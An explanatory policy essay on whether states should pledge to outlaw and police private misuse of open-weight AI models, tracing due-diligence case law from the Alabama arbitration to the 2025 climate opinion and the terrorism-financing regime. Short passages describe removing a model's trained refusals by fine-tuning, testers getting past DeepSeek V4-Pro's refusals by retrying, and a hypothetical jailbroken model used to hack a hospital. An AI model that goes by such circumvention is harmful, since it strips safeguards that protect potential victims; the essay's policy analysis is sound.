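# State duties to stop private misuse of open-weight AI models

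## What a pledge to police private AI use would involve

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its trained parameters, so anyone can download, alter and run it. The developers of many of the best-known AI systems instead keep the model on company servers and customers send it requests over the internet, which gives the company a chance to notice someone planning a crime and cut them off. No company has that chance with a published model, and much of the work of stopping misuse falls to governments. Misuse also becomes a matter between governments, since the person running the model and the people it harms may live in different countries.

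States have argued for well over a century about what they owe each other when private people cause harm across borders. More recently, they have taken on detailed duties to police terrorist financing and the private trade in weapons of mass destruction. A pledge to outlaw and police dangerous private uses of AI models would add a similar duty.

### Models on a server and models on a disk

An AI model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output through a long series of calculations. These calculations use numbers called parameters, or weights, which the developer sets by training the model on a great many examples. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model.

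Developers choose how much of a model to release. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, set out a scale of access that starts with models no outsider can use, moves through chatbots and programming interfaces, and then reaches models whose weights can be downloaded. Some of the services in the middle let customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own examples) while the company keeps the weights. People often call downloadable models "open source", but Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, think the term usually overstates how much the developer has shared, since the training data and code tend to stay private. Those missing parts hardly matter to a government worried about misuse, because the weights alone are enough to run a model and to retrain it.

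According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a developer that releases a model's weights permanently loses the means to detect and disrupt misuse, ban users, improve the safeguards as people find holes in them, and withdraw the model. Whatever the developer trained into the weights remains, chiefly a tendency to refuse harmful requests, but a user who has the weights can often train that out. Sometimes retraining is unnecessary. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused AISI's hacking exercises, and the testers got past the refusals by trying a few more times.

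Users can also get round some safeguards on closed models with cleverly worded prompts, according to *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency. But the company running the model has a chance of seeing them do it.

No one can recall a published model. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete it, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a real barrier to casual misusers, but people who already have copies can still pass them on. The French company Mistral released Mixtral 8x7b through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that, according to NTIA, was designed so that no single party could control it. A country that blocks a hosting site at home does not thereby keep its own companies' models off that site. China bans Hugging Face, yet 41 percent of the models downloaded from it come from Chinese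 companies, Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper wrote in The Wire China in June 2026. Licence terms are also weak. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but Özcan and colleagues cite allegations of Chinese military use.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call release "one-directional": a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. (Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes such models, co-developed the framework, so this is not just a complaint from opponents of openness.)

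The largest models take a lot of hardware and skill to run and fine-tune, which limits misuse in practice. For that reason, Tse and colleagues expect the misuse of frontier models to come mostly from well-resourced actors. Someone without a data centre has to rent computing power from a cloud company. This makes cloud computing a control point, meaning a service or supply that a misuser needs and that the state can regulate. Made-to-order DNA synthesis is another, for anyone who wants to turn a model's advice into a pathogen.

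### What a state owes for private people

Such a pledge would concern the conduct of non-state actors. The UN Security Council defined the term in 2004 in Resolution 1540, which deals with private access to weapons of mass destruction. The United Nations' *Frequently Asked Questions on Resolution 1540 (2004)* quotes the definition as an "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State". The Council deliberately included more than terrorists, and the definition also fits a ransomware gang, a company or a teenager.

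A state answers for such people because they are under its jurisdiction, meaning its legal power to make rules for people and enforce them. A state can often make it a crime to harm its residents from abroad, but its police ordinarily cannot search a house or arrest anyone on another state's territory without that state's consent. A country under attack may therefore be unable to enforce its law against the attacker unless the other government acts, which is why it might want that government to promise in advance that it will.

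A pledge to police private AI use could impose an obligation of result, under which a state must achieve a particular outcome, or an obligation of conduct, under which it must make a proper effort but does not break its word merely because the effort fails. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, discussed this distinction in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. The judges tied obligations of conduct in environmental law to due diligence, a duty to use all the means at the state's disposal. When the danger comes from private persons, due diligence requires the state to take reasonable measures against the harm they may do to others. The judges also warned that the line between conduct and result is not always sharp, and that neither kind of obligation is automatically more demanding.

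No government can guarantee that nobody on its territory will ever misuse a model, so a pledge to prevent all misuse would be worthless or soon broken. A pledge to pass a law is more definite, since a government either has the law or doesn't. *The ICJ and the climate crisis*, the law firm A&O Shearman's summary of the court's 2025 opinion, gives the adoption of national policies as an example of an obligation of result, meaning a duty to achieve a specific outcome. The lawyer Russell Buchan, in *Cyberspace, Non-State Actors and the Obligation to Prevent Transboundary Harm*, applies the same reasoning to harm done through computer networks, arguing that states must have the laws and institutions needed to prevent and punish it, not just try to have them. A pledge about AI misuse would probably combine duties to achieve a result with duties to make an effort.

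### Three promises a state could make

A government can promise to restrain its own use of AI, for instance by never letting a machine decide on a nuclear launch. Talk between Washington and Beijing of "keeping human judgment firmly in command", in the words of US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent quoted in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), can be read partly as a promise of this kind. Such a promise binds officials whom the government commands, so the government could keep it fully while a gang in its capital used a downloaded model to attack foreign banks.

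An access pledge is a promise to keep certain AI models out of private hands altogether. Access controls can mean limits on who may send requests to a model, on who may sell its services, or on the release of its weights, according to *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. A government can tighten limits on requests or sales after a mistake, but a mistaken release of weights is permanent. An access pledge for open-weight models therefore has to work before publication, and in every country with a capable developer.

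Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* gives the main argument against relying on access controls for long. The cost of building the best model keeps rising, but the cost of matching any given level of ability falls quickly once somebody has reached it. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later. Controls aimed at the frontier can focus on the few organisations able to afford it, but controls aimed at a fixed ability, such as helping a novice make smallpox, have to cover more and more people with cheaper and cheaper equipment. Nuclear controls never faced this problem. Toner compares it to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year, until inspectors had to take an interest in anyone with a large enough plot of land.

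Open-weight models already follow closely behind closed ones in at least one dangerous ability, hacking. AISI found that the open-weight models it tested in 2026 performed as well on hacking exercises as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the lag was six to ten months. Developers also keep releasing new open-weight models. When UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared, the Chinese company Moonshot AI had scheduled the model's weights for release within days, though the British and American testers judged Kimi K3 well below the best closed models at hacking. An access pledge signed now could cover future models but not those people have already downloaded.

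A use pledge is a state's promise to outlaw and police certain private uses of AI models. It assumes the model is already out and regulates what people do with it. It leaves alone the large majority who download models for ordinary reasons, such as keeping patients' records on their own machines or adapting a model to a language that big companies neglect. The idea has drawn some diplomatic interest. Loke and Casper report in The Wire China that US media listed misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors among the topics for the 2026 Beijing summit.

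The weakness of a use pledge is that much of criminal law works by threatening punishment, which comes after the harm. That may be tolerable for a stolen database, but it plainly isn't for an engineered epidemic. This is the best reason for access controls on unpublished models, even if they delay access by only a year or two. Toner supports limited delays of that sort, mainly to give society time to strengthen its defences; policing is not central to that argument. A state could make both pledges without contradiction, but it cannot sensibly rely on an access pledge for models that are already public.

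### Four duties and one attack

Suppose a person in state A downloads an open-weight model that a company in state B built and published. They modify it so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, run it on their own hardware and use it to break into the network of a hospital in state C, where doctors lose access to patients' records. The company in B doesn't know about the attack. The hospital's technicians see machines failing and perhaps some network addresses, which may belong to hijacked computers in other countries. The police in A have no reason yet to investigate.

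Under a use pledge, C's complaint would be mainly against A, which may have no AI industry at all. If B had given an access pledge that covered this model, the complaint would be mainly against B. An access pledge can therefore achieve a fair amount with only a few signatories, as long as they include every country whose developers matter. A use pledge has a gap wherever a misuser can find a government that hasn't signed or doesn't care. Under a use pledge, A would have four duties.

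**Prohibit.** A must have a law against what this person did. Most countries already punish breaking into a hospital's computers, with or without AI, so the pledge adds little unless it also covers earlier steps, such as removing a model's safeguards or sharing the altered copy. Tse and colleagues note that one such alteration can give a great many users an unsafe model. They also describe defenders who adapt open-weight models to look for vulnerabilities. This can involve much the same technical work, so a law that ignored intent would prohibit both. Having the law is the part of the pledge closest to an obligation of result. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* is a precedent, since it requires states to "adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws" on private weapons activity.

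**Prevent.** A must make a reasonable effort to stop such attacks before they happen, which is an obligation of conduct. If the attacker had rented computing power, A could have required the cloud company to know its customers and report suspicious ones, but this attacker used their own machine. According to *Unleashing AI for Peace*, an article in the Arms Control Association's magazine, detection of misuse for weapons "has gone out the window" once capable models run on local hardware. That may be too sweeping, since people who plan attacks also buy things, talk to each other and make mistakes. But A has far less information than a company monitoring its own servers. Better defences at the hospital would also help, though those are mostly up to C.

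**Investigate and punish.** After the attack, A must try to find the person and bring them to court. This requires attribution, which means establishing who carried out an act and from where. A closed model's developer might have logs that show this, but no such logs exist for an open-weight model unless the user or a hosting company kept them. Researchers are trying to mark the weights of individual models so that investigators can recognise them later, but Bengio and colleagues report that making those marks survive modification is still an unsolved problem. Even a mark that survived might identify only the model, which many people may have downloaded.

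A pledge would involve cooperation between states, because the damage and the first clues are in C, the suspect is in A, and the engineers who know the model best are in B. C will probably have to ask A for evidence through mutual legal assistance, the formal procedure for requesting another state's help in a criminal case. Estonia's government said in 2019 that states should try to develop ways of helping an injured state identify, attribute or investigate a malicious cyber operation when it asks. CCDCOE's *Due diligence*, an entry in a cyber law reference work, reproduces that statement along with the Czech government's view that any judgement of a state's efforts should consider its capacities. A poor state with three cybercrime officers would therefore owe less than a rich one, which is fair to A but does little for the hospital.

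The attack by itself does not show that A broke its pledge. If A had no law against it, A was in breach before the attacker downloaded the model. If A had the law, C has a strong complaint if A's police ignored its request for help, but probably none if they worked hard and found nothing. Due diligence appeals to a country in C's position because, as Coco and de Souza Dias (2021) explain in *'Cyber Due Diligence'*, it offers a way to hold states accountable for harmful operations launched from or routed through their territory, even without attribution. C would have to show a connection with A's territory and that A did less than it reasonably could, but not that A's government was behind the attack. A holds most of the evidence about whether it did enough.

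Any pledge to police private AI use raises the questions of whether a state can carry it out and whether other states can tell if it has. The conduct may take place on a private computer that no company or official can see, and a country that reports no attacks may be policing well or may not be looking for them.

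## Courts define the duty to stop private harm, 1872 to 2025

A state may have duties to other states when people under its jurisdiction harm them, even if it has signed no pledge about AI. Judges and arbitrators defined these duties in disputes about warships, mines, hostages, rebels, a massacre and the climate. They usually asked what the government had done about the private act, rather than treating the act as the government's own.

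### Britain and the *Alabama*

During the American Civil War, agents of the Confederacy, the breakaway southern states, bought ships from private yards in neutral Britain. A Liverpool yard built the most notorious of these ships, the *Alabama*. Two other vessels sent from Britain brought its equipment to the Azores. The *Alabama* reportedly captured and destroyed seventy American vessels.

In 1871 the two countries agreed to send the dispute to five arbitrators, who met in Geneva. Their treaty set three rules, which appear in the Tribunal of Arbitration's *The Geneva Award in the "Alabama" Claims*. One required a neutral government to use due diligence to stop anyone fitting out a ship in its jurisdiction if it had reasonable ground to believe the ship would make war on a friendly country. The arbitrators found that Britain had failed to do this. American diplomats had warned the government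 while the *Alabama* was being built, but its orders to detain the ship came too late. British colonies later let the ship into their ports instead of seizing it.

Britain pleaded that its law gave officials too little power. The Foreign Enlistment Act of 1819 forbade equipping a ship for a foreign war, but the Confederates had legal advice that they could buy an unarmed hull and add the guns elsewhere. In an award printed in The London Gazette in September 1872, the arbitrators rejected "the plea of the insufficiency of the legal means of action". They didn't explain why, but the likely reason is that Parliament could change the law, and a government that could use its own statutes as an excuse would be setting the limits of its own duty. Perhaps for the same reason, a colonial court's acquittal of another ship, the *Florida*, did not help Britain.

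The *Shenandoah* left London as a merchant vessel and became a warship near Madeira. The arbitrators unanimously found that Britain had shown no lack of diligence up to that point. By three votes to two, they held Britain responsible only for what happened after the ship reached Melbourne, where it secretly recruited men. So a raider's departure from a British port did not by itself prove negligence. In total, the arbitrators awarded the United States $15.5 million in gold.

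The case is a slightly weak precedent for a general duty. According to *The Treaty of Washington*, a history of the settlement, Britain denied in the treaty that the three rules had been law during the war. It agreed to let the arbitrators apply them anyway, and both countries promised to follow them in future and to ask other naval powers to do the same.

### Proving what a government knew

On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than forty sailors died. Britain sued Albania in the new International Court of Justice. Britain suspected that two Yugoslav warships had laid the mines with Albania's agreement, but the judges found the evidence too weak for such a serious charge and never established who had laid them.

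The case then depended on whether Albania had known about the mines. In its *Judgment of 9 April 1949*, the International Court of Justice held that control of a territory does not prove that a government knew, or should have known, of every unlawful act there, and does not shift the burden of proof. But a government may have to explain itself, and cannot simply claim ignorance. Because a state's exclusive control keeps direct evidence out of the victim's reach, the court let the victim rely more freely on indirect evidence, provided it left no room for reasonable doubt.

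Some of that evidence concerned Albania's behaviour. Albania had watched the channel closely, and its forces had fired towards British cruisers in May 1946. When the British navy swept the channel in November and found 22 mines, Albania opened no inquiry. It protested against the minesweepers but not the mines, which would be odd if someone had mined its waters without permission.

Other evidence concerned what Albanian lookouts could see and hear. The nearest mine lay 500 metres from the coast, and experts estimated that laying the minefield took at least two hours. The court sent experts to the site, where they tested a motor ship without lights on a moonless night. From the lookout post at St George's Monastery, they heard its engine at 1,800 metres and saw the ship at 570 metres. The judges concluded that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge. Albania had therefore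 broken every state's duty not to knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate the rights of others. It could at least have warned the approaching ships. The vote was eleven to five, according to the court's summary, *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)*.

Albania also claimed that British warships had violated its sovereignty by sailing through the channel on 22 October, but the judges rejected this by fourteen votes to two. They held unanimously that the British navy did violate Albania's sovereignty with its November sweep, which it carried out without Albania's consent, partly to secure the mines before anyone could remove them. An injured state may therefore draw inferences about what happened on another state's territory, but it may not go in to collect the evidence. This is a serious handicap when the activity is less conspicuous than a ship laying mines, such as a program running on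 someone's laptop.

### Governments that could act and governments that could not

In November 1979, militants overran the US embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. In *Case Concerning United States Diplomatic and Consular Staff in Tehran* (1980), the International Court of Justice treated the attack as the first of two phases. The militants were not yet acting for Iran, so the attack was not Iran's own act. Iran had still broken its treaty duties to protect diplomats and consular staff. Its authorities knew those duties, knew from the embassy's calls for help that the need was urgent, and had the means to respond. Iranian forces had ended an earlier attack on the same embassy that February.

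The second phase began when Ayatollah Khomeini, Iran's leader, endorsed the occupation. The judges held that from then on the militants were agents of the state and Iran was directly responsible for their actions. A government that neglects its duty to stop a private act is responsible for that neglect, and if it adopts the act as its own, it is responsible for the act too.

Unlike Iran, which plainly could have acted, the Democratic Republic of the Congo probably could not have stopped the rebels at issue in *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2005), a case before the International Court of Justice. Congo had sued Uganda for invading it, and Uganda replied that Congo, then called Zaire, had tolerated rebels who attacked Uganda from Zaire's eastern border. The judges agreed that a state must not tolerate such groups. But they did not treat Zaire's inaction as toleration, because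 rebels hostile to each government had operated in that remote border area and neither government had been able to stop them.

Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2021), in *Due diligence as a secondary rule of general international law*, quotes a British instruction to consuls that was passed to an American ambassador in 1913. Under that instruction, a government unable to control insurgents was not liable for the damage they caused unless it had been negligent and might have prevented the damage.

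Some of the judges in the Congo case thought the court had been too lenient on Congo. *Dissenting opinion of Judge ad hoc Kateka* objects that Congo's "inability to control events along its border" kept recurring in the judgment, and that the court treated the two sides unequally. Judge Peter Tomka wrote that neither difficult terrain nor the absence of officials relieves a state of its duty of vigilance. This seems right, within limits. A government that cannot defeat rebels can still cut off their money or warn its neighbour, and showing that it did not tolerate them is easier than showing that it did what it reasonably could. The ruling can still be reconciled with the *Alabama* award, because a legislature can usually fix a weak law, while a government may be unable to retake a mountain range from rebels.

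The same judgment gave Uganda a duty outside its borders. Ugandan troops were occupying Ituri, a district of eastern Congo, so the judges held that Uganda had to take measures against looting there by private persons as well as by its soldiers. It had no such duty for rebel groups it did not control elsewhere in Congo.

### Effort, influence and actual harm

The court gave its fullest account of a duty to prevent in its 2007 judgment in the Bosnian Genocide case. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces had murdered more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica. The judges held that Serbia had not committed the genocide, since it had not directed or controlled the killings, but that it had broken its duty under the Genocide Convention to try to prevent them.

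The judges explained that this duty is an obligation of conduct, which requires a state to use all means reasonably available to it. How much a state must do depends on its capacity to influence the people involved, which depends on distance, political ties and what the law allows. Serbia had a great deal of influence because it had paid for and equipped much of the Bosnian Serb army. The duty begins when a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk, so it applied to Serbia even if its leaders did not know that a massacre was certain.

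Serbia could not avoid responsibility by arguing that its efforts would have failed. Several states acting together might succeed where one would not, and accepting the argument would give each an excuse to do nothing. The judges declared a breach but awarded no money, because Bosnia had not shown that proper efforts by Serbia would have averted the massacre.

They added that a state breaches the duty to prevent genocide only if genocide takes place. Carelessness alone therefore does not breach it. A use pledge could be stricter by requiring laws and police work whether or not anyone is harmed.

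All these cases concerned particular emergencies, but in July 2025 the court applied due diligence to the everyday emissions of lawful businesses. Its advisory opinion on climate change does not bind states as a judgment would, but it was unanimous, only the fifth unanimous advisory opinion in the court's history according to the American Society of International Law. The judges found that states have a duty to prevent significant harm to the climate under customary law, the unwritten law based on what states do and accept as binding. According to A&O Shearman, the duty also covers states outside the climate treaties and includes regulating public and private operators.

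The judges called the standard of diligence "stringent", given how serious the threat is, but allowed for differences between states' capabilities. Foster (2025), in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, reads the opinion as requiring states to "do their utmost" to limit climate change.

Two other points in the opinion matter for private harm in general. Hausfeld's *The ICJ Advisory Opinion* explains that private emissions are not the state's own acts, but that a state may be responsible for failing to limit them. Clifford Chance's *ICJ clarifies the legal duty of states to safeguard the climate* (2025) quotes the judges' view that the "diffuse and multifaceted" nature of the conduct does not rule out a duty to prevent the harm, even when many people each cause a little of it. It is uncertain how far these points apply to other subjects, because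 few private harms have evidence comparable to climate science showing what the risk is and which measures would reduce it.

### Four questions about a government's conduct

No court has set out the whole duty as a list. Taken together, though, the rulings suggest four questions to ask about a government accused of failing to stop private harm:

1. Did it have jurisdiction or control over the people responsible, or over the place they acted from?
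2. Did it know of the risk, or should it have known?
3. Did it have the capacity to do something useful about it?
4. How serious was the harm, or the harm it should have expected?

*Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, reduces the practical conditions for the duty to power over the source of the risk and awareness of the risk. But "power" here covers both jurisdiction and capacity, and a state can have one without the other. Zaire had jurisdiction over its eastern border but little capacity to police it. Serbia had a great deal of influence over the army that attacked Srebrenica, although the town was in another country and outside Serbia's jurisdiction.

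Knowledge is the hardest condition to define. The Corfu judges spoke of a state "knowingly" allowing harm, whereas the Bosnian Genocide judges also counted what a state should normally have learned. If only actual knowledge counted, a government could avoid the duty by not looking for harm. Oyarzábal (2026) argues in *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence* that the duty has historically included the vigilance expected of good government, and that better technology raises the standard for what a state should know. But the Corfu judges rejected the idea that control of territory implies knowledge of all that happens there, so the duty can't require a state to know everything.

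States differ in their **capacity** to stop private harm. In a 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States, the judges considered whether Nicaragua was to blame for arms crossing its territory to rebels in El Salvador. They observed that the United States, with far greater resources, had not managed to stop the traffic either. Oyarzábal wants the law to consider each state's ability without making the duty depend entirely on it, and suggests international cooperation for states that cannot meet the duty alone.

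The **seriousness** of the harm affects both whether a state has a duty and how demanding that duty is. In the Trail Smelter arbitration of 1941, the arbitrators held Canada responsible for damage that fumes from a privately owned Canadian smelter had done to land in Washington State, but they limited the principle to cases with serious consequences. The *Alabama* arbitrators had called for diligence "in exact proportion to the risks", and the climate opinion takes a similar approach. It is unsettled whether a minimum level of harm applies outside environmental law. Oyarzábal reports that several states argued in the climate proceedings for a due diligence duty with no such minimum.

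### One general rule or many particular ones

Lawyers disagree about whether these questions apply to every kind of cross-border harm. On the broad view, due diligence is a rule in its own right, and every state must make reasonable efforts to stop serious harm to others from its territory. On the narrow view, it is only a standard of conduct for how hard a state must try to carry out a duty that another rule imposes, so an injured state must identify that other rule before it can complain. Signatories to a use pledge would not need to resolve this disagreement, because the pledge itself would impose the duty.

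Corfu Channel is the best evidence for the broad view. The treaty on naval mines applied only in wartime, so the judges relied on "general and well-recognized principles" and described the duty as one that every state has. The arbitrator in the 1928 Island of Palmas case also made a good argument from sovereignty. A state that claims the exclusive right to act on its territory prevents other states from protecting themselves there, so it owes them some protection in return.

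Most of the other rulings fit the narrow view better, although Corfu is hard to reconcile with it. The *Alabama* arbitrators applied three rules from a treaty, and the Tehran judges applied the conventions on diplomats and consuls. The Congo case drew on the rules against supporting or tolerating armed groups that attack another state. In the Bosnian Genocide case, the judges said they were not setting a general rule for every treaty containing a duty to prevent. Even the climate opinion, though broad, concerns an established duty to prevent environmental harm. States have had much the same argument about cyberattacks for over a decade.

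International lawyers distinguish primary rules, which set out states' obligations, from secondary rules, which determine when a state is responsible for a breach and what the consequences are. They usually treat due diligence as a primary rule. Mackenzie-Gray Scott thinks it could also work as a general secondary rule for deciding when states are responsible in connection with private conduct. This is a proposal for developing the law, and the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility contain no such rule.

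The Commission, a UN body of legal experts that clarifies and helps develop international law, added due diligence to its programme in 2025 and appointed the New Zealand barrister Penelope Ridings to lead the work. A notice for a lecture by Ridings raises the question of whether the climate opinion opened the door to a general duty not to harm other states' rights and interests, or limited due diligence to a standard attached to other duties. Her first report, which the Commission discussed in 2026, surveys the history and identifies questions for later reports. According to UNIDIR, the report describes the legal character of due diligence as unclear.

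Oyarzábal, a member of the Commission, agrees with Ridings that it is too early to take a categorical position on whether due diligence belongs among the primary or secondary rules. He also warns against simply copying the environmental rules, which are the most developed, into every other field. *ILA Study Group on Due Diligence in International Law First Report* (French and Stephens, 2014) set out to compare how different branches of international law use the idea and find common ground, but Oyarzábal says the study group was discontinued because it lacked a workable method.

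The UN General Assembly's legal committee met in late October 2026 to discuss the International Law Commission's reports. Ridings says on her page *International Law Commission* that states have been asked for examples of their practice to help with her second report. The Commission's *Due diligence in international law* (2026) lists the final outcome as "work in progress".

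## Terrorism law makes states police private money, 1999 to 2026

The International Law Commission may need years to say what due diligence requires in general, but governments have had much of the answer in writing since 1999 for one kind of private conduct, paying for terrorism. They agreed that each country must make it a crime and that banks must check their customers. They also send officials to examine how well other countries comply, so there is unusually good evidence on what such promises achieve.

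### The 1999 Convention

By the late 1990s there were treaties against hijacking, hostage-taking and bombing, but none dealt expressly with financing these acts. According to a U.S. Congress treaty document, France led the G8 group of large economies in pressing for a treaty on financing. This led to the United Nations' *International Convention for the Suppression of the Financing of Terrorism* (1999).

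Under the Convention, a person commits the crime of financing terrorism by wilfully providing or collecting funds with the intention or knowledge that someone will use them for a terrorist act. A terrorist act is any offence under nine earlier treaties, or any other act meant to kill or seriously injure a civilian in order to intimidate a population or put pressure on a government. Prosecutors don't have to show that anyone spent the money on an attack.

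Each state that joins must make this a crime in its own law and have ways to find and freeze the money. If it learns that a suspect may be on its territory, it must investigate. If it does not extradite the suspect, it must pass the case to its own prosecutors "without exception whatsoever". It must also give other states "the greatest measure of assistance" with their investigations, and it cannot refuse on the grounds of bank secrecy.

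The article on prevention affects ordinary business the most. States must take "all practicable measures" against preparations on their territory, including making banks identify their customers and report suspicious transactions. They must at least consider making banks keep records for five years. States can control the money through banks because it is hard to move much of it without one.

The convention also protects suspects. A state may refuse to extradite someone or share evidence if it has substantial grounds to believe that the other government wants to punish the person for their religion, ethnic origin or political opinion. States must treat anyone in custody fairly, which includes respecting their rights under human rights law.

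### The Security Council extends the duty to every state

A treaty binds only the states that join it, and this one still lacked the 22 ratifications it needed to enter into force on 11 September 2001. Seventeen days after the attacks on New York and Washington, the UN Security Council took a quicker route by adopting *Resolution 1373 (2001)* under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. The resolution's operative decisions bind every member state. According to the United Nations (2001), the meeting ran from 10:50 to 10:53 p.m.

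The resolution orders every state to criminalise the financing of terrorism, in words close to the Convention's, and to freeze terrorists' assets "without delay". States must also deny safe haven to those who finance, plan, support or commit terrorist acts, make planning and preparing such acts a serious crime, control their borders and give other states early warning. Some paragraphs only call upon states to act, for example by joining the 1999 Convention, and that wording does not ordinarily create a binding duty.

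The rule on safe haven resembles the duty in the older court cases, where judges asked whether a government had tolerated armed groups, but its wording is stricter. States must "prevent" terrorists from using their territory against other states, with no allowance for limited capacity. Congo could not have met that standard on its eastern border, and probably no state could meet it every time. The rule makes more sense as an obligation of conduct, although nothing in the wording requires that reading.

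To monitor compliance with Resolution 1373, the UN Security Council set up a committee of its own members and called on states to report within 90 days on what they had done. In *Resolution 1377 (2001)*, the Council recognised that many states would need help to meet all the requirements. The committee can ask questions and point out gaps, but Resolution 1373 gives it no power to impose penalties. The Council used the same method for weapons of mass destruction in Resolution 1540, making a general law for all states and creating a committee to monitor it.

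### Ukraine tests the Convention in court

The Convention does not specify how much evidence one state must supply before another has to act. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) had to decide this in a case that Ukraine brought against Russia in January 2017. Armed groups linked to two self-declared republics in Donetsk and Luhansk had been fighting in eastern Ukraine since 2014. Ukraine accused Russia of failing to stop people on Russian territory, including officials, from funding attacks on civilians. It blamed the same groups for shooting down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 with a missile system that it said came from Russia.

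Much of the ICJ's decision in *Ukraine v. Russian Federation* (2024) depended on the meaning of "funds", which the Convention defines as "assets of every kind". Ukraine argued that this included weapons, but the judges concluded that it covers only resources provided for their monetary value. They based this on the treaty's provisions on matters such as bank secrecy and cross-border cash, and on its purpose of cutting off terrorists' finances. Gold, oil, artwork and cryptocurrency can count as funds, but weapons and training camps do not. Giving a militia the money for a missile launcher may therefore be terrorism financing under the Convention, but giving it the launcher is not, though other laws may well forbid that.

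International Law Blog's *Narrow interpretation of the term funds by the judgement of 31 January* (2024) observes that most of Ukraine's claims relied on a broad reading of "funds", so the narrow reading affected the outcome. The judges also held that the Convention does not cover financing by a state itself, though Russia still had to stop its officials from funding terrorism as individuals.

The judges then said that a funder must know the money is for terrorist acts. A court may infer this knowledge if the group receiving the money is notorious for such acts, for instance because a UN body has described it as terrorist. One state calling the group terrorist is not enough. The judges lacked the evidence to call any of the groups in this case notorious.

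Ukraine relied on five duties in the Convention. Each had its own trigger, and the judges found that Russia had broken only one.

| Duty | What triggers it, or what the complaining state must show | Finding against Russia? |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Credible information, even if general, that an alleged funder may be on the state's territory | Yes |
| Freeze funds | Reasonable grounds to suspect that the funds are for terrorist financing | No |
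| Prosecute | At least reasonable grounds to suspect an offence | No |
| Give legal assistance | A request that describes the terrorist acts and indicates that the funder knew of them | No |
| Cooperate in prevention | Specific practicable measures that the state failed to take; no completed offence is necessary | No |

The breach concerned diplomatic notes that Ukraine sent in 2014. Two notes from August named suspects, gave account details and described the kinds of things the money had bought. That was enough to require a meaningful investigation. In October Russia asked for "factual data" without explaining what was missing. Its fuller reply came in July 2015, almost a year after the first note. Russia had cleared two people and said that several others did not exist in the country or could not be found. The judges noted that Russia generally answered requests for legal assistance within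 one or two months. They held that if Russia had trouble identifying people, it should have worked with Ukraine to do so.

The same notes did not oblige Russia to freeze the accounts they listed, because they described the groups' alleged attacks only vaguely and did not show that the funders knew the money was for such attacks.

Ukraine based its complaint about legal assistance on 12 requests. Nine concerned weapons or the attacks themselves, and the other three lacked detail. The judges could not tell how cooperative Russia had been overall. Ukraine said it had made 91 requests, of which Russia had carried out 29. Russia counted 814 requests and said it had fully carried out 777. Governments that disagree this much about the number of requests would have trouble agreeing on whether either had made a reasonable effort.

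Ukraine's claim about prevention failed even though the judges read the duty broadly. The duty covers all reasonable and feasible measures, and a state can breach it even if nobody commits the crime. In the Bosnian Genocide case, the court had held that a state breaches its duty to prevent genocide only if genocide actually occurs. The judges explained that the Genocide Convention obliges states to prevent a harmful act, while the terrorism financing convention obliges them to cooperate in preventing it. Ukraine, however, had not identified specific measures that Russia should have taken against private funders, and its evidence about the border again concerned weapons. Russia also had no duty, in the circumstances, to list the two self-declared republics as terrorist groups.

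The court found by thirteen votes to two that Russia had failed to investigate, and rejected Ukraine's other claims under the Convention by ten to five, according to the ICJ's press release, *The Court delivers its Judgment in the case* (2024). One of the two dissenters on the investigation, Judge Tuzmukhamedov, thought the majority had set the threshold too low, according to an ICJ summary. Ukraine had asked for compensation but received, more than nine years after the first note, a declaration that Russia had broken the Convention and must still investigate properly supported allegations.

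The ruling suggests that, under a use pledge, the duty to investigate would be the easiest for an injured state to enforce. Even that could be difficult for the country whose hospital is attacked, because the hospital may have only a few network addresses, whereas Ukraine had names and account numbers. The definition of the crime would matter just as much, because a law that covered only the attack might not cover whoever removed the model's safeguards, much as the Convention does not cover the person who supplies the missile.

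### Other governments as examiners

The figure for how quickly Russia answers legal requests came from a report by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which does the routine checking that a court cannot. The G7 countries set up the FATF in 1989, according to NGM's *About the FATF*, a summary of its latest annual report. It had 39 members in 2022, and nine regional bodies extend its work to most of the world, according to its own review of the system (FATF 2022). More than 200 countries and territories have committed to its 40 Recommendations on money laundering and on the financing of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction, although these are not a treaty.

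In a mutual evaluation, officials from other states judge a country's laws and how well they work.

1. The country's turn comes. AMLP Forum's *FATF's fifth round procedures introduce a risk-based, time-sensitive evaluation cycle* describes a six-year cycle that gives priority to places with higher risks, larger financial sectors or outdated assessments.
2. Assessors compare the country's laws with the 40 Recommendations. This measures technical compliance, meaning whether the required laws and bodies are in place. FinIntegrity calls it a largely paper-based exercise.
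3. The assessors then consider effectiveness, meaning whether the laws and bodies produce the intended results in practice. FATF lists 11 "immediate outcomes" that a working system should deliver. The assessors also visit. In Latvia's case the visit lasted from 4 to 15 November 2024, according to eucrim's *MONEYVAL Sixth Round Mutual Evaluation Report on Latvia*.
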